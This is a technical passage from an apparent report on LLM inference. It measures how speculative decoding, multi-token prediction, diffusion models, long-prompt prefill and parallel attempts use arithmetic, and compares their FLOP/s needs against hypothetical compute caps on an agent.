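*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. They cover 11 open models on H100s and H200s, with five drafting methods and batches of up to 64 sequences. The best method for each model made a single stream 1.3 to 4.3 times as fast. The table shows results for five of the models that ran on H100s, when writing code.

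| Model | Type | Speedup, batch of 1 | Speedup, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gemma-4-31B | dense | 4.3× | 2.0× |
| gemma-4-12B | dense | 4.0× | 1.3× |
| Qwen3-14B | dense | 2.1× | 1.2× |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | mixture-of-experts | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | mixture-of-experts | 1.7× | 2.1× |

On the dense models, the gain shrinks as the batch grows. The mixture-of-experts models gain less at a batch of one, because each drafted token may need experts the chip would not otherwise read. At a batch of 64, the chip is already reading most of the experts, so the drafted tokens add fewer new ones to read.

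The fastest method for gemma-4-31B has the model check 16 tokens per pass. If a pass takes at least as long as in ordinary decoding, the stream needs up to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, compared with 1.9 × 10^12 without drafts. The stream therefore runs 4.3 times as fast using up to 16 times as much arithmetic per second.

Ma and colleagues also used the chips' hardware counters to find where checking becomes limited by arithmetic. On the small dense model Qwen3-4B, checking 16 drafted tokens per sequence reached that limit at a batch size of 32 on an H100 and 16 on an H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed but almost twice the measured memory bandwidth. Ordinary decoding stayed far below the limit at every batch size they tried. Around the batch size where arithmetic became the limit, drafting also went from saving energy to wasting it, because the model doing the checking rejected most of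 the drafted tokens.

The gain also depends on the text. Every drafter had fewer tokens accepted in conversation than in code. One trained for Qwen3-Coder had 5.9 tokens accepted per pass on code but only 2 to 3 on conversation, with the same amount of checking. Coding agents therefore stand to gain more than chat users.

Checking several tokens at once adds little time only if the software reads the weights once for all of them. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports a case on Apple hardware where it didn't. With llama.cpp and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, a pass over two tokens took 51 ms and one over five tokens took 165 ms, because the program read the weights again for each token. Speculative decoding with four drafts halved the speed. Other software on the same kind of hardware took 35 ms for one token and 42 ms for five.

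Extra chips can speed up drafting too. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B ran almost five times as fast on average as it did with ordinary decoding, and its tests show that using more compute for drafts reduces the delay further.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction replaces the separate drafter with small drafting parts, called heads, attached to the large model. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes them as a chain in which each head takes the internal state of the one before it and predicts one more token. The heads can be very small because, unlike a separate drafter, they start from what the large model has already computed.

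In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) measured the effect for one user at a time on an A10G, a modest data-center chip. The model was Google's Gemma 4 E4B with 4-bit weights, and a small companion model from Google drafted two tokens per pass. Sah sent 360 requests, half with drafting and half without, covering plain text, reasoning problems and software tool calls. Drafting raised output speed by a factor of 1.91 to 2.19, from about 97 tokens per second to between 193 and 205 for the three kinds of task.

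Each pass yielded 2.37 to 2.60 tokens out of a possible three. The large model therefore did only 16 to 27 percent more arithmetic per token, not counting the drafter's work, and generation was about twice as fast. Speed rose less than tokens per pass because drafting and checking made each cycle roughly a fifth longer.

A drafter can also be a compressed copy of the large model. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. The batch starts large and shrinks as the shorter answers finish, until a few long answers delay the whole training step. The system decodes normally while the batch is large and turns drafting on when a roofline calculation predicts a speedup.

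With Qwen2.5-7B, the drafter used the same weights in 4-bit form, and the large model accepted 98.1 percent of its tokens. The drafter proposed 8.3 tokens at a time on average, and each pass of the large model yielded 8.6. This cut the time for writing answers by 24.2 percent and the whole training step by 15.6 percent. The saving is modest for so many tokens per pass because the drafter runs once for every token it proposes, and each run reads a quarter as many bytes as a pass of the large model. Since the drafter has as many parameters as the large model, each token also took about twice the usual arithmetic.

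Drafting at the wrong time could erase the benefit. With Qwen2.5-14B, a version that drafted throughout with a fixed draft length took 3.8 percent longer than ordinary decoding. The version that drafted only when batches were smaller, and adjusted its draft length, took 17.1 percent less time.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from a stretch of masked or random tokens and refine all of them together over a number of steps, so they don't have to write tokens in order. If a model can settle several tokens per step, it needs fewer passes than an ordinary model. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reports claims that Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs' Mercury reach up to ten times the speed of strong ordinary models.

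In exchange, the model does far more arithmetic. The simplest design reprocesses the prompt and the entire answer at every step, and a common setting is one step per answer token. With a prompt and an answer of 128 tokens each, every step processes 256 tokens and settles one on average, which takes 256 times as much arithmetic with the weights as ordinary decoding. A block-wise design refines one block at a time and keeps a cache for the rest of the text. With blocks of 32 tokens and one token settled per step, it takes 32 times as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding. Settling eight tokens per step would reduce this to four times.

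*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) breaks the speed down as

$$\text{tokens per second}=\frac{\text{FLOP per second}}{\text{FLOP per token}}.$$

Diffusion raises both the FLOP a model performs per second and the FLOP it needs per token. On a chip with idle arithmetic units, the gain in FLOP per second can outweigh the extra FLOP per token, which makes the model faster. If a cap already fixes the FLOP per second, diffusion makes the model slower because each token still needs more FLOP.

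Kim and colleagues compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. They calculated, using a roofline analysis for an Nvidia A6000, that Llama's decoding is memory bound, while the simple diffusion design becomes compute bound for texts longer than a few hundred tokens, even at a batch size of one. Slower arithmetic would therefore slow the diffusion model's output even for a single user.

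But the extra arithmetic did not make the open diffusion model faster. Block-wise decoding was two to three times as fast as the simple design, but still slower than Llama when it settled one token per step. On an A100 with short prompts, Llama's throughput kept rising up to a batch size of 16, while block-wise diffusion leveled off at a batch size of about 8, with much lower throughput.

Published speeds can also make diffusion models look faster than they are. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that earlier tests treated a diffusion model taking 1,024 steps to produce 1,024 tokens as being as fast as an ordinary model. The answer often took up only 200 to 400 of those tokens, and the rest were end-of-text markers. An ordinary model would have written a 200-token answer in 200 passes. Most diffusion models lose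 a good deal of quality when limited to 128 steps.

By 2026, diffusion was being used in speculative decoding. DFlash, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues tested, uses a small diffusion model to draft a whole block of tokens in one pass. The large model still checks every token, so a poor draft slows generation but doesn't reduce the quality of the output. DFlash gave the fastest single stream on five of the 11 models, including gemma-4-31B, which it sped up 4.3-fold.

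### Reading a long prompt

A cap would affect a single agent most during prefill, because processing one agent's input can keep the arithmetic circuits busy without any other users. SemiAnalysis puts the median input of recorded coding-agent requests at 140,000 tokens. If none of that input is cached, GLM-5 needs about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP for the weight multiplications alone, which eight B200s could do in 0.3 seconds at their rated 8-bit speed.

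If a cap held the server to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about what GLM-5 uses to decode 494 tokens per second, processing the same prompt would take almost five minutes. The model would then process prompt tokens no faster than it generates output tokens. Attention could nearly double the time if every layer scans the whole context for relevant tokens.

Most of an agent's prompt is usually old, though, because each request repeats the conversation so far and adds a new instruction or tool output. If the server reuses the KV cache for 99.2 percent of the prompt, the highest median share possible in these recordings, only about 1,100 tokens are new. The next table gives the time for the arithmetic with weights.

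| Cap on the agent (FLOP/s) | 140,000 new tokens | 1,100 new tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^16 | 11 seconds per ten prompts | 0.01 seconds |
| 10^15 | 11 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 10^14 | 1.9 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 4 × 10^13 | 4.7 minutes | 2.2 seconds |

Counting attention to the rest of the conversation might raise the last figure to about five seconds. Even that delay would noticeably slow an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

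The 99.2 percent is a theoretical maximum that assumes the server keeps every cache. At a cache hit rate of 90 percent, the agent would have to process 14,000 tokens per request, which takes 28 seconds at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Operators can move caches from the chip's memory to the server's ordinary memory and then to disk, but they eventually delete some. An agent that opens a large set of files for the first time has no cache for them.

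Some newer models make reuse harder. Most layers of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Software can't rewind this state to an arbitrary point, so it has to save copies. According to SemiAnalysis, vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. If a new request departs from the old text between two copies, the server may have to reprocess up to 32,000 tokens. Reprocessing 32,000 tokens would take about a minute at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a model with as many active parameters as GLM-5.

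### Several attempts at one task

An agent can also use idle arithmetic by trying the same task several times at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an agent that tries one at a time needs ten attempts on average. If it makes 32 attempts at once, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and this takes little longer than a single attempt. This works only if the agent can recognize a correct answer, for example by running tests on a program, and if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

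The chip processes the attempts as a batch. On the dense models that Ma and colleagues measured, running 32 sequences instead of one lengthened the time per token by only 9 to 34 percent. On the mixture-of-experts models, each token took 2.5 to 4 times as long, mainly because the chip had to read more experts. A cap that left room for only one stream at full speed would force the agent to make its attempts one after another or to slow them all down.

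### Comparison with a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s

The estimates below are for a model with GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters and leave out attention. The first two rows assume about 154 passes per second, the estimated rate for GLM-5's run at 494 tokens per second. This rate is too high for 16 checked tokens, because the additional experts would slow each pass. The diffusion row assumes a model that is ten times as fast as GLM-5 and does 32 times as much arithmetic per token.

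| Case | FLOP/s needed | Fraction of 10^20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-token prediction, 4 tokens checked per pass | 5 × 10^13 | 1/2,000,000 |
| Speculative decoding, 16 tokens checked per pass | 2 × 10^14 | 1/500,000 |
| Reading 140,000 new tokens in one second | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1/8,900 |
| Diffusion at about 5,000 tokens per second | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1/7,800 |
| 1,000 parallel attempts at 494 tokens per second | 5 × 10^16 | 1/2,000 |

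An agent could get much closer to the cap by combining parallel work with long prompts. If it started 1,000 helpers and each read a different 140,000-token set of files within the same second, they would need about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. About 9,000 helpers would reach the cap and fully use at least 22,000 B200s. Twice that many would need two seconds to finish reading under the cap.
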